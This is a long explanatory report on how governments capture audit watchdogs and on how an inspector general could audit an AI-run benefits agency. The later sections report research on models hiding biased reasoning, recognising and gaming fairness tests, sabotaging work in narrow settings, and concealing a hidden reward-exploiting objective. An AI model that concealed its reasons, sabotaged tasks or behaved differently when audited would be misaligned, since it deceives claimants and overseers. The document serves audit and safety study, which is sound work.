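| Forcing the head out | Tanzania's Controller and Auditor General, 2019 | Unconstitutional (2022) |
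| Forcing the head out | Ghana's Auditor-General, 2020–21 | Unconstitutional (2023) |
| Withholding reports | Turkey's Court of Accounts, 2012 | Some limits on audits struck down (2012) |
| Using a friendly court | Poland's ombudsman, 2021 | The ruling was itself the method |

### Loyal appointments: Hungary's State Audit Office

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, enough to choose the head of the State Audit Office without votes from other parties. It chose László Domokos, who had been one of the party's deputy leaders in parliament and had just been re-elected as a Fidesz candidate, according to *The Hungarian State Audit Office's assault on democracy* (2018), an opinion piece in Hungarian Free Press. Fidesz didn't have to change any law to do this, and the office kept its staff and its powers, which include checking the finances of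 political parties and penalising those that break the rules.

In 2017 Hungary's audit office penalised Jobbik, a nationalist party and then the largest in the opposition, for renting billboards at a discount, which the auditors treated as an illegal donation. Jobbik had to pay 331 million forints within 15 days and stood to lose the same amount again later, about $2.4 million in all. A second penalty, of 273 million forints over the 2018 campaign, left the party close to insolvency, as Dunai (2019) reported for Reuters. In May 2020 the office also suspended state funding for another opposition party, the Democratic Coalition, saying that its accounts were false (XpatLoop, *Hungarian Audit Office Suspends DK Party Funding*, 2020).

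It is harder to establish whether the office was biased than its critics suggest. Some of them complained before the 2018 election that Fidesz had escaped such investigations, according to the Budapest Business Journal's *Opposition sees ÁSZ fines as politically motivated*. But the State Audit Office of Hungary's own summary, *Audit of Campaign Funds*, shows that it audited the campaigns of Fidesz and its rivals that year. It later audited Fidesz's ordinary finances for 2020 and 2021. Gergely Arató, a Democratic Coalition politician, made the narrower charge that the office had fined every opposition party and never Fidesz. The office firmly rejected his accusation that it was acting on political orders, Daily News Hungary reported.

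Fidesz may have broken fewer rules, or the auditors may have read the rules more strictly for everyone else. A court could have compared the cases, but Arató pointed out that the law gave parties no right of appeal. The lack of appeal mattered as much as the appointment, because a biased auditor can do much more harm to the opposition, and even bankrupt it, when no judge can overturn its decisions.

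Domokos's successor, László Windisch, took over in 2022 for a 12-year term. Parliament elected him by 136 votes to 23 on the recommendation of Fidesz and its ally, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungarian parliament elects State Audit Office head*. Under him the office ordered five opposition parties to hand over 261 million forints that it said they had received illegally from abroad for the 2022 campaign. But its report on Hungary's central bank, whose governor had been Orbán's economy minister, also led to a criminal investigation into the suspected loss of several hundred billion forints, as Népszava's *Windisch László* (2026) notes. Windisch said his auditors had found no proof of influence "from above", partly because they lacked the powers to look for it.

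### Abolishing the office: Hungary and Mexico

Fidesz took a more direct approach to András Jóri, the data protection commissioner, who policed the use of personal data by companies and the state. Parliament had elected him in 2008 for six years, and he had since carried out prominent investigations into the government's handling of data. In July 2011 parliament passed a new data protection law. The law abolished his office at the end of the year and created a new authority the next day, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal*. This ended Jóri's term early without anyone having to dismiss him or accuse him of anything.

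The European Commission sued, and the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled against Hungary in *Commission v Hungary* (2014). EU law required data protection authorities to be completely independent. The judges reasoned that a state could end a supervisor's term early only on "overriding and objectively verifiable grounds", in the words of SCL's *Data Protection Independence for Supervisors*. Hungary's old law had allowed removal only on such grounds, and the government had not relied on any of them. A government can redesign an office, but it has to let the person in charge finish the term or show a real reason for ending it early.

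The ruling came in April 2014, more than two years after Jóri lost his post and only months before his term would have ended. Privacy Laws & Business took it to imply that he should return to office, but he never did, and the new authority stayed in place. The case depended on an EU directive about personal data. No similar directive protects national audit offices, so the Commission could not have challenged Domokos's appointment in the same court.

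Mexico's National Institute for Transparency (INAI) could order federal agencies to release documents, which made it stronger than most bodies of its kind. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador called it expensive and useless. In 2023 it almost stopped working, although the law had not changed. INAI needed five of its seven commissioners for a formal meeting, but terms ran out, the president vetoed two replacements and the Senate chose no others. The four remaining commissioners could not decide appeals for months, until the Supreme Court allowed them to meet without a quorum.

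Congress then abolished INAI and several other autonomous bodies by constitutional amendment in December 2024, under López Obrador's successor, Claudia Sheinbaum. The government argued that ministries could do the same work for less money. Since March 2025 a ministry has handled most of INAI's work, and the president can dismiss its minister at will. A Mexican who thinks an agency is hiding a document now has to complain to another part of the same government. INAI had no obvious way to challenge its abolition, because an amendment passed two months earlier had barred the courts from reviewing constitutional amendments.

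Merging offices can save money, and some countries have too many small ones. A fair test is whether the new body can still rule against the government and whether its head is as hard to dismiss as the old body's. The head of Mexico's replacement body is clearly easier to dismiss.

### Forced departures: Tanzania and Ghana

In late 2018 a UN radio journalist asked Tanzania's Controller and Auditor General, Mussa Assad, why so little happened after his audits, and he answered that parliament was weak. The Speaker summoned him to explain the remark, and in April 2019 the National Assembly resolved to stop working with him. That November, President John Magufuli replaced him when his first five-year term ended.

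Whether this was a dismissal depended on how one read the law. The government treated the job as a five-year term that the president could choose not to renew. Assad's defenders argued that the constitution let an auditor general stay until retirement age. The High Court agreed with Assad's defenders in December 2022. By then Magufuli was dead and Assad's successor had been in office for three years.

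In Ghana, Auditor-General Daniel Domelevo disallowed about $1 million that the government had paid to a consulting firm, Kroll, and held a senior minister and others liable for it. In mid-2020, President Nana Akufo-Addo told him to take 123 days of accumulated leave. When Domelevo objected, the presidency raised it to 167 days.

When Domelevo returned to work in March 2021, the audit service's board told him that its records gave an earlier date of birth than the one he used, which would put him past the retirement age of 60. President Akufo-Addo's office then announced that Domelevo had retired. Akufo-Addo never had to use the constitutional procedure for removing an auditor general, which would have required him to show cause. Civil society groups sued, and in May 2023 Ghana's Supreme Court ruled that ordering Domelevo on leave had been unconstitutional.

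Both men were vindicated too late to get their jobs back. The American inspectors general are in much the same position, since a court found that the president broke the law but did not reinstate them. A president who expects a ruling only after two or three years may well think that removing an auditor carries little risk, particularly if the replacement signs the audits in the meantime. An automatic order keeping the auditor in office during the case would change that calculation. Court orders kept Lisa Cook in her post at the US Federal Reserve while she challenged her removal.

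### Withheld reports: Turkey's Court of Accounts

A government can also interfere with what auditors publish rather than with the auditors themselves. Turkey's Court of Accounts audits public spending on parliament's behalf, and members are supposed to have its reports on individual ministries and agencies when they debate the budget. A law passed in July 2012 narrowed what the auditors could examine, and that autumn the court's leadership did not send parliament the reports.

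The Constitutional Court struck down some of the new limits in December, but the budget debate went ahead without the missing audits. An audit report is much less useful to a legislator after the vote than before it. The auditors may have done everything properly up to that point, so an outsider looking at the audit court's staff, budget and legal mandate could have missed the problem.

This method is easier to reverse than abolition. The Court of Accounts later resumed publishing reports on agencies, and Turkish journalists and opposition politicians have found plenty in them to embarrass the government. It is unclear why the reports are still published, but perhaps they do the government little harm because prosecutors rarely act on them.

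### A captured court: Poland's ombudsman

Adam Bodnar, a human rights lawyer, became Poland's ombudsman in September 2015, shortly before the nationalist party Law and Justice took power. He challenged many of its laws, especially those affecting the courts. The party could not easily dismiss him, and it did not need to during his first five years in office.

Bodnar's term ended in September 2020, but parliament could not agree on a successor. The lower house, which Law and Justice controlled, had to choose one, and the Senate, where the opposition had a narrow majority, had to consent. A statute allowed an ombudsman to stay until the next one took office, so Bodnar remained in office.

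Law and Justice legislators then asked the Constitutional Tribunal whether that statute was constitutional. The party had been filling the Tribunal with its own choices since 2015, and one of the judges in the case had been a Law and Justice member of parliament until 2019. In April 2021 the Tribunal ruled that an ombudsman could not stay in office past five years. It gave parliament three months to change the law, and Bodnar left in July.

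The legal argument had some basis, since the constitution does set a term of five years. The ruling still looks like capture because of who requested it, who issued it and the fact that it could have left citizens with no ombudsman. The party did not get the office, because the Senate rejected its candidates. Both chambers eventually settled on Marcin Wiącek, a law professor whom the opposition also supported. The requirement that both chambers agree had produced the deadlock that made Bodnar vulnerable, but it also kept a loyalist from replacing him.

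### Marian Banaś, the loyalist who turned

In August 2019 Law and Justice appointed its own finance minister, Marian Banaś, to a six-year term as president of Poland's Supreme Audit Office (NIK). Within weeks a television programme reported that rooms were being rented by the hour in a building he owned in Kraków. The party's leaders asked him to resign, and he refused. The prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, spoke of a "plan B", but the party did not have the votes to change the constitution.

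Banaś became one of its most damaging critics. In May 2021 NIK published an audit of the presidential election that the government had tried to hold by post a year earlier, during the pandemic. The vote never took place, but preparing for it cost more than 70 million złoty. The auditors concluded that Morawiecki had no legal basis for ordering the preparations, and NIK referred the matter to prosecutors.

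Several protections made this possible. The president of NIK has a fixed term, and parliament can remove him only on narrow grounds, such as a criminal conviction. He is also immune from prosecution unless the lower house lifts his immunity. The prosecutor general, who was also the justice minister, asked the house to lift Banaś's immunity in 2021, but it had not done so by the time the governing party lost power. Banaś also had a large staff of professional auditors who knew how to examine an election budget, whatever his reasons for wanting it examined.

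He also had personal reasons. Investigators were looking into his finances, and the party had tried to get rid of him, so he had little to gain from loyalty. Quarrels like this one are not a reliable check, but the case suggests that secure tenure can matter more than who makes the appointment, because it lets an official change sides and keep the job. A US inspector general at a large department who did the same could be removed in 30 days, or sooner if the president ignored the notice rule.

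### Which institutions fall first

V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, asks experts to rate countries' political institutions. According to its 2021 democracy report, governments that weaken democracy tend to attack the media and civil society first, then deepen political divisions, and undermine elections only later. This supports the general idea that governments weaken the checks on their power before they undermine elections, but it provides little evidence about audit offices.

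V-Dem's closest measure of how strong audit offices are is a question about how likely a body such as an auditor, prosecutor or ombudsman is to investigate illegal conduct by the executive. A country's score could fall because the government captured its prosecutors, even if its auditors carried on as before, so the measure can't show whether weak audit offices come before democratic decline or result from it.

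An attack on an auditor is a bad sign, but it doesn't show that a democracy is about to collapse. In Ghana, the opposition won the presidency in a competitive election in 2024, four years after Domelevo's forced leave. The order of events also varied between countries. Hungary's governing party filled the top audit post within months of taking power, years before the penalties that crippled Jobbik. Poland's governing party targeted the Constitutional Tribunal first, and the Tribunal then helped it against the ombudsman. Mexico's government abolished INAI only after a landslide election had given it the votes to amend the constitution.

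Governments plausibly have reason to take over appointments early where they can, because doing so takes little effort, few voters notice, and the official then stays for many years. But these are well-known cases that people remember because the watchdog lost. A proper comparison would need to include governments that tried and gave up, which attract much less attention.

### Restoration in Poland

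Law and Justice lost its majority in October 2023, and Bodnar became justice minister that December, but winning the election did not give him control of the institutions. The president can veto legislation, and the new coalition was well short of the three-fifths majority needed to override him. When the government passed bills to reform the Constitutional Tribunal in 2024, President Andrzej Duda referred them to the Tribunal. The government also stopped publishing the Tribunal's rulings, which made it easier to ignore a captured court but set a precedent for ignoring any court.

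Bodnar lost his post as minister in July 2025. Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice had supported, became president the following month for a term that runs until 2030, so the presidential veto remains. NIK needed much less repair. Banaś's six-year term ended in 2025, and parliament chose Mariusz Haładyj as his successor through the ordinary procedure.

### Restoration in Hungary

Hungary's new government had the opposite problem. In April 2026 Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won 53.2% of the vote and 141 seats, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungary's post-Orban reckoning*. That is more than the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution, so Magyar could remove almost anyone from office. It was still unclear how he could do so without copying Orbán.

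Peter Magyar told the senior officials he called "Orban's puppets", including the head of the audit office, to resign by May 31 or face removal (bne IntelliNews, *Peter Magyar unveils cabinet line-up, demands Orban-era officials resign by May*). Most did not leave by then. In June the government dismissed the head of another audit body, the Government Control Office, simply on a minister's proposal (Galgóczy, 2026, *Újabb vezető távozik*). That office belongs to the executive, and its head had no protected term.

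Hungary's parliament ended President Tamás Sulyok's term by constitutional amendment on July 13. The government said it had lost confidence in him and accused him of failing to guard the constitution, according to the Warsaw research institute OSW (2026). Sulyok criticised the amendment but signed it. Bence Rétvári, who leads the parliamentary group of a small party allied with Fidesz, objected that the holder of the country's highest office could now be removed "with a single sentence at any time" (bne IntelliNews, *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok*).

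His objection is a good one, although he was not the ideal person to make it, because his party had supported the law that abolished Jóri's office. Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026) asks whether the removal is a justified defence of the rule of law in extraordinary circumstances or a breach of it. Supporters of the removal can reply that Fidesz gave its appointees long terms to keep power after losing an election, and that respecting those terms would reward the plan. Both arguments apply to Windisch, whose term lasts until 2034.

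Magyar announced a full review of the audit office on July 23. The office replied that it audits the government, not the other way around. It also noted that it was examining the campaign finances of Magyar's party (HVG, *Magyar Péterék felülvizsgálnák az Állami Számvevőszék működését*, 2026). Magyar said that he would not put the office under the government and did not want to design the reform around one man, though he hinted that he would welcome Windisch's resignation. Windisch has refused. In October, the lawyer Botond Fülöp warned that the existing rules allow his removal only under strict conditions (Mucsi, *A Vidéki prókátor figyelmeztetett, nem lesz egyszerű eltávolítani az Állami Számvevőszék elnökét*, 2026).

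The government even depends on Windisch to remove Ferenc Biró, the president of the Integrity Authority. Orbán's last government created this anti-corruption body because the EU had frozen funds over corruption. In June 2026 prosecutors charged Biró with embezzlement and other offences, and put the damage at more than 140 million forints. Only Windisch, as head of the audit office, can ask a court to remove him (Átlátszó, *After our question, ruling party Tisza changes wording of proposed amendment*). Windisch sued after the election, but the court rejected the suit because he had filed it too late, and he appealed (Grica 2026, *Windisch László fellebbezett, hogy elmozdítsa Biró Ferencet az Integritás Hatóság éléről*).

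Tisza's first attempt to reform the Integrity Authority shows how easily reforming a watchdog can harm it further. Under the bill, the authority's two vice presidents could have lost their jobs along with Biró, even if they had done nothing wrong. Prosecutors accuse Biró of preventing those two vice presidents from doing their work. When journalists from the investigative news site Átlátszó asked Magyar about the clause at a press conference, he defended it at first, but the government then deleted it. The rest of the bill gave the authority more power over procurement and politicians' asset declarations.

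The government has also created a new body instead of relying on the old ones. In August parliament elected Anna Unger to lead the National Asset Recovery and Protection Office, which can investigate and prosecute (Szekely, 2026, *Anna Unger becomes head of Hungary's top anti-corruption body NVVH*). She received 145 votes, only a few more than the number of seats Tisza holds. An office like this can act faster than an audit office that only reports. But if its support comes mostly from one party, the next government may treat it as that party's office.

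Windisch was still in his post on November 16, 2026, as were the heads of the supreme court, the courts' administration and the competition authority, whom Magyar had also told to leave. Windisch told parliament that day that he might be speaking for the last time, and denied Magyar's claim that his office was not investigating illegal financing of the Fidesz campaign. Tóth-Szenesi (2026) adds in *„A miniszterelnök nem mond igazat”* that Windisch is the partner of Magyar's former wife, which makes it harder for either man to look impartial.

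Windisch also complained that prosecutors were not helping his auditors and that a ministry would not answer questions about documents officials had allegedly shredded. The party that now governs wants him to leave, and his office has until April 12, 2027, to finish its audit of the campaign, including that party's finances.

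## Checking the decisions of an automated agency

Suppose a national benefits agency uses AI to decide a million claims a year. A language model reads each application, checks it against government records and drafts a decision letter. Twenty officials approve the letters. The agency grants about 800,000 claims and refuses about 200,000.

Somebody has also set the system to refuse self-employed applicants from one town, where the mayor has quarrelled with the minister. This hidden rule turns away 1,000 people a year who qualify for the benefit, or 0.1% of all claims. Their refusal letters give another reason, such as insufficient proof of income. An inspector general (IG) now begins a routine audit with no particular suspicions.

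### The records an auditor needs

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, separate three ideas that people often run together. A system is transparent if information about it is available, and explainable if people can understand how it reaches its results. It is auditable if an independent party can check it against a set standard, which may be possible even when nobody can explain the model. That depends heavily on records, and the IG would need at least these:

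| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The law and the agency's own rules | What should the decision have been? |
| The instructions to the model | Did anyone tell it to apply a different rule? |
| The model version and its settings | Which system handled this claim? |
| The input data | What information did the system have? |
| The output, with any stated reasons | What did the system recommend? |
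| Changes by officials | Who overrode the system, and why? |
| Appeals and their results | Which refusals turned out to be wrong? |

Caputo would require agencies to keep much of the system-level material in a "Model and System Dossier". The dossier would also contain a log of every change to the system, the names of the officials who can authorise changes, and any limits that a supplier's contract puts on disclosure.

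If the hidden rule is in the model's instructions and the agency hands over the genuine ones, the audit could take only an afternoon. But the rule might be in a separate filter, or the model might have learned it in training, in which case the IG might have to inspect the model itself. The agency might also hand over a copy of the instructions with the rule removed. Verma and colleagues list missing logs and poor documentation among the main obstacles to AI audits, so the IG may have to infer the rule from the decisions.

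### Sampling cases

The traditional method is to draw claims at random and decide each one again by hand. If a rule affects a share *p* of claims, each claim has a probability of 1−*p* of being unaffected. The chance that all *n* claims in a sample are unaffected is (1−*p*)^*n*, so the chance of drawing at least one affected claim is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For the hidden rule, *p* is 0.001.

| Claims in the sample | Chance of at least one affected claim |
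|---|---|
| 45 | 4% |
| 300 | 26% |
| 480 | 38% |
| 2,995 | 95% |

Some real audits use samples near the top of this table. Under the financial audit manual that GAO (2026) publishes with CIGIE, an auditor who finds no deviations in 45 items can conclude with 90% confidence that a control fails no more than 5% of the time. That is reasonable for checking whether managers sign invoices. US states check 360 or 480 paid unemployment claims a year, depending on the state's size, plus 150 of each of three types of denial, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025). Samples of this size can measure common errors. In the letter's specimen report, a sample of 128 denials of one type gives an estimate that 11.55% were improper, give or take about six percentage points. But these samples are far too small to find a rule that affects one claim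 in a thousand.

The IG can do better by sampling only refusals. The rule accounts for about 0.5% of them, so a sample of 598 would give her a 95% chance of drawing at least one it caused. But she would miss a rule that pays the minister's friends.

An auditor whose sample includes an affected claim may also fail to recognise it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on pairs of loan applications with identical finances. In one pair, adding one sentence about the applicant's religion changed the decision. The model's reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one case and acceptable in the other, and did not cite religion in either. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision flipped, its reasoning cited religion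 only 12.4% of the time.

An auditor who read just one of those files would probably have accepted the explanation. If the IG recognises only one affected claim in five, *p* effectively falls to 0.0002, and she needs a sample of about 15,000.

Ordinary mistakes also make a hidden rule harder to detect. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six language models on insurance claims and found that they were right about whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, but right about both that decision and the amount in only 48% to 73%. In an agency with error rates like these, one more wrongly refused plumber would look like another ordinary mistake. An auditor who checked whether the agency paid but not how much would also miss many of the errors.

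### Comparing outcomes between groups

With complete records, the IG can compare how often different groups succeed across all million decisions. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) mentions two such measures from employment. New York City requires a report of each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Under the US four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination.

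Suppose people in the town file 20,000 claims a year. Without the hidden rule, the agency would grant 16,000 of them, or 80%, as it does elsewhere. With the rule, it grants 15,000, or 75%. The town's grant rate is then about 0.94 times the rate elsewhere, well above the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires, even though the agency has wrongly turned down a thousand people.

A proper statistical test is more sensitive. With 20,000 claims, chance alone would rarely move the town's approval rate by more than about half a percentage point, so a gap of five points would stand out. But the IG will see the gap only if she compares towns. If she compares only men with women, or one ethnic group with another, she will probably find nothing, because the victims will be spread thinly across every group.

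The gap also wouldn't prove that anyone had done anything wrong, since the town might have more seasonal workers or a local office that gives people less help with their paperwork. The gap is useful mainly because it shows the IG where to look. The hidden rule affects 5% of the town's claims, so a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one claim the rule affected.

### Rerunning past cases

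The IG can also rerun old applications through the system and compare the results with the recorded decisions. If a result differs, the agency may not have decided the application the way it says it did. It may have given the system different instructions, for example. Matching results are only weak evidence that the decisions were fair, because a system with a hidden rule would apply it again in the rerun.

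Mismatches can also have innocent causes. If the agency updated the model between March and November, a November rerun of a March claim tests a different system. Versions are easy to lose track of. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) requested the "latest" version of a model in its main experiments and did not record which version answered. Caputo thinks that an update that materially changes who gets a benefit should count as a change to the rule itself, so the agency would have to announce and explain it.

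The output can also vary by chance. Language models normally choose their words partly at random. An operator can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, but identical requests can still produce different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mostly to changes in how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the total. Servers handle requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change that order. The researchers sent one model the same request 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, according to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*. Changing the type or number of chips can have a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds the problem especially pronounced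 in models that reason at length, since a tiny early difference can change the reasoning that follows.

A model can word its output differently from run to run and still reach the same decision. In a separate stability test for the rubric study, about 3% of verdicts on one set of answers changed at least once in five runs, and all the verdicts that changed were borderline. Other tasks are less stable. *Street-Level AI* (2025) found that two runs of the same model could rank the same households markedly differently for homelessness help.

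The IG should therefore rerun each claim many times. If the agency refused a claim that the system grants in 19 of 20 reruns, she should investigate. If the system grants it in 11 of 20, chance could easily explain the refusal, though the claimant might reasonably object to losing a benefit because of server load.

Exact reruns are technically possible. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a model on a local machine, handling one request at a time from a fixed random starting point, gives exactly the same output each time. For busier servers, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that making runs repeatable causes an average slowdown of about 34%. The agency would have to accept that slowdown when it first decides each claim, because making only the audit copy repeatable would not reproduce the original run.

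None of this helps if an outside supplier runs the model and has retired the old version, or treats its settings as a trade secret. Caputo wants agencies to document their audit rights and explain what a supplier will not disclose. To allow reruns, the contract would also have to make the supplier keep each old version working for as long as anyone might audit its decisions.

### Changing one fact

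In the most powerful of these tests, the IG changes one fact in a real claim and runs it again. She could take claims from all over the country and change the address to the mayor's town. If about 5% of them come from self-employed people who qualify, as in the town itself, 59 altered claims would give her a 95% chance of seeing at least one approval turn into a refusal. She would need a random sample of 2,995 claims to have the same chance of picking up a wrongly refused one, and its file may look perfectly normal. She would have to run both versions of each altered claim several times to rule out chance, but each run costs little. In a country with 500 towns, she could test every town with 29,500 altered claims.

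She still has to think of changing the town. Arcuschin and colleagues automated this step by having one model read applications and suggest facts that might matter. Their program then created paired versions of each application and kept the facts that changed decisions without appearing in the stated reasons. They used it to test seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions and found biases that earlier researchers had missed, such as one related to how formally an applicant wrote. A program like this might well suggest ethnicity or age, but a minister's private quarrel is harder to guess. Rules that combine two facts are also easy to miss, since putting the town on a salaried nurse's application would not change the decision.

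An AI system may also recognise that it is being tested. For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. When a request listed candidates who were identical except for a name, or even a hobby, the models ranked them all equal. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test about 89% of the time. When the researchers hid the comparison among candidates of varying quality, the models volunteered that description only 2% of the time.

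The disguised tests found no demographic bias that remained after statistical correction. Being first on the list helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference did, so a careless auditor could mistake the effect of list order for discrimination. An auditor could also miss real bias by using tests that are too bare. *AgentFairBench* (2026) describes earlier work in which instructions against bias worked in bare tests but stopped working once the researchers added realistic detail.

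An IG should therefore send test claims through the ordinary application channel and make them look like everyone else's, especially since whoever wrote a hidden rule could also tell the system to suspend it during an obvious audit. She can also test her own method. Vohra and Ravikiran tested theirs by planting disparities of known size in their data, and they reliably recovered the large ones but not the smallest. The IG could have a colleague add an invented rule to a copy of the system and see whether her team finds it. If the team misses it, their failure to find a hidden rule in the real system is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

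### Whether officials review or just sign

The agency will say that a person approves every letter. The IG can begin checking this claim by using the payroll to count the officials who approve them. If 20 officials approve a million letters a year, each approves 50,000. At 1,700 working hours a year, each letter gets about two minutes, which is long enough to read it but hardly long enough to check it against the file.

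Computer records may show whether officials opened the evidence and how often they changed the result. Caputo's dossier would include whether officials actually use the discretion they have on paper. A low rate of changes may mean that the system is accurate or that officials are approving whatever it recommends. The IG can help to determine which by checking a sample of the recommendations. If 5% of the sample is wrong and officials change only 0.2% of recommendations, they are catching at most about one error in 25.

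She can test this directly by inserting invented claims whose recommendations contain obvious mistakes and counting how many the officials stop, as long as she withdraws the claims before any money goes out. She can also ask some officials to decide real claims before they see the recommendation. If these officials disagree with the recommendation far more often than colleagues who see it first, those colleagues are probably deferring to the machine.

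Even conscientious officials might not notice the town rule. Each would see some 10,000 refusals a year, all with plausible reasons attached, and the rule would account for only about 50 of them. A clerk in the town's own benefits office might have noticed it within weeks.

Auditors can also check whether the people in charge still understand the system they approve. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a test for this, designed for AI companies. Auditors choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible for it to explain it without an AI system's help. If they can't, the company pauses any release that depends on that work until they can. The auditors want to know whether these people understood the work when they approved it, so they give little notice and ask follow-up questions that a rehearsed answer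 would not cover. By the same sampling formula, if a quarter of the work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure, but if only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits.

Some evidence supports the underlying worry. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which software developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well. They also cite a 1996 study in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked automated advice more carefully, which suggests that the prospect of an audit might by itself lead to more careful checking.

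In the benefits agency, an IG could ask the head of claims what the last update changed, which applicants it made worse off and how anyone would know if it were failing. She wouldn't need to ask how the model works inside, which Bodkin and colleagues don't expect even AI developers to explain fully. They also want failed audits to carry no disciplinary consequences, so that people answer openly. That suits an IG badly because she also investigates misconduct, and officials may not trust her to keep the two roles apart. The test also measures knowledge rather than honesty, so the official who wrote the town rule might pass it.

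### Easier or harder than auditing people?

The best argument that AI makes auditing easier is that an auditor can experiment on it. She can submit the same claim twice with different addresses and compare the decisions, but a clerk might notice the repetition. Human decisions are also inconsistent. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examined decisions on releasing defendants on a personal bond and found that most judges decided similar cases the same way only 60% to 80% of the time. The decisions also depended heavily on which judge a defendant got. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the cases, but it makes a deliberate pattern harder to detect. Caputo notes that correcting a shared system corrects every later case, whereas overturning one biased official's decision on appeal does little for anyone else.

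A shared system spreads abuse just as efficiently, with far fewer clerks who might report it. The reasons on file are also weaker evidence. Caputo warns that an explanation for an AI system's output may be made up afterwards. Officials also make up reasons afterwards, but an IG can compare one official's answers with a colleague's. If she asks a model why it refused a claim, its answer is as doubtful as the reasons on file.

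An inspector general could uncover things that no audit of clerks would find if she had full and unaltered records, a working copy of the system as it was when it made the decisions, and permission to send it test claims. Without this access, she is probably worse off than she would be auditing clerks. The agency and its supplier control most of it.

Caputo would give agencies a reason to grant it. Under his proposed principle of "deference to audit", courts would presume the technical side of an AI-assisted decision to be reasonable if the agency had audited its system to a set standard and had the result independently verified. Challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw. But the choice of tests would matter a lot, because an agency that compared only men with women could pass its audit while the town rule stayed in force, and a plumber who was refused would have little chance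 of finding out why.

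## Checking the AI model behind the decisions

Suppose the inspector general (IG) of the benefits agency checks all of last year's million claims and finds nothing wrong. She now knows how the system treated people in an ordinary year, but not what it would do if an official told it to find reasons to stop the benefits of everyone who had joined a protest. Nobody has given it that order, so its past decisions don't show how it would respond.

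If an auditor checks a million randomly chosen cases and finds no failures, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about three in a million, but only for cases like those. If the model would misbehave only during a disputed election, and there hasn't been one, no sample of past cases, however large, would reveal the problem.

An AI model with a spotless record might obey a terrible order, and so might a clerk. But a thousand clerks would not all react the same way, whereas an agency that relies on one model may get the same reaction a thousand times.

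An experiment at Anthropic shows that an AI model can behave badly on only a narrow range of tasks. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. On other work, except for coding that resembled their training, the three made no more suspicious mistakes than harmless versions did, and blatant sabotage was close to zero. An auditor who had sampled only the tasks where they behaved normally would probably have passed all three.

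The IG therefore has to examine the model itself, and what she can learn depends on what the agency and its supplier let her see.

### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out early on why it matters how much an auditor can see. They distinguish these levels:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she can establish |
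|---|---|---|
| Black-box | She can send requests and read the answers | That a failure exists, if she finds a request that triggers it |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible word | How close the model came to a different answer |
| White-box | All the model's settings and internal activity, and the ability to train it further | What information the model holds internally, and whether a little training brings out hidden abilities |
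| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Where a problem came from and what the developer knew about it |

With black-box access, the IG could invent a protest, give the improper order and see whether the model complies. Compliance would prove the fault, but a refusal would show only how the model reacts to that order in that wording. The IG cannot try every possible request, so a black-box audit can show that a fault exists but cannot guarantee that there is none. Because the audit tests the system as a whole, the IG could also find that applicants from one town fare badly without learning whether the cause is the model or a filter that someone placed in front of it.

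Casper and colleagues illustrate white-box access with a model that may be adjusting its answers to each user's politics. An auditor could try to read the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the auditor can't, the model probably has no such information to act on, and this is better evidence that it treats users alike than a long series of even-handed answers. The test would help the IG less with the town rule, because the model reads each applicant's address and will almost certainly represent the town internally whether or not the town affects the decision.

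Training data can be more direct evidence. If somebody trained the model to refuse people from the town, the examples they used may still be on file, and she could search them for the town's name.

The case for more access is disputed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit, and points out that the results of such access are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Black-box access also exposes fewer of the supplier's secrets. The value of white-box access depends on the tools for using it, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judged that methods for interpreting a model's internals were very far from reliable enough to certify that a model is safe.

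### Experiments with hidden objectives

Researchers can measure how good auditors are by planting a fault and asking them to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train a model using a second program, called a reward model, that scores its answers. The researchers wrote fictional documents describing 52 quirks of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films. They then trained a model to exploit these quirks for high scores instead of serving the user's interests, and to conceal this.

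Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

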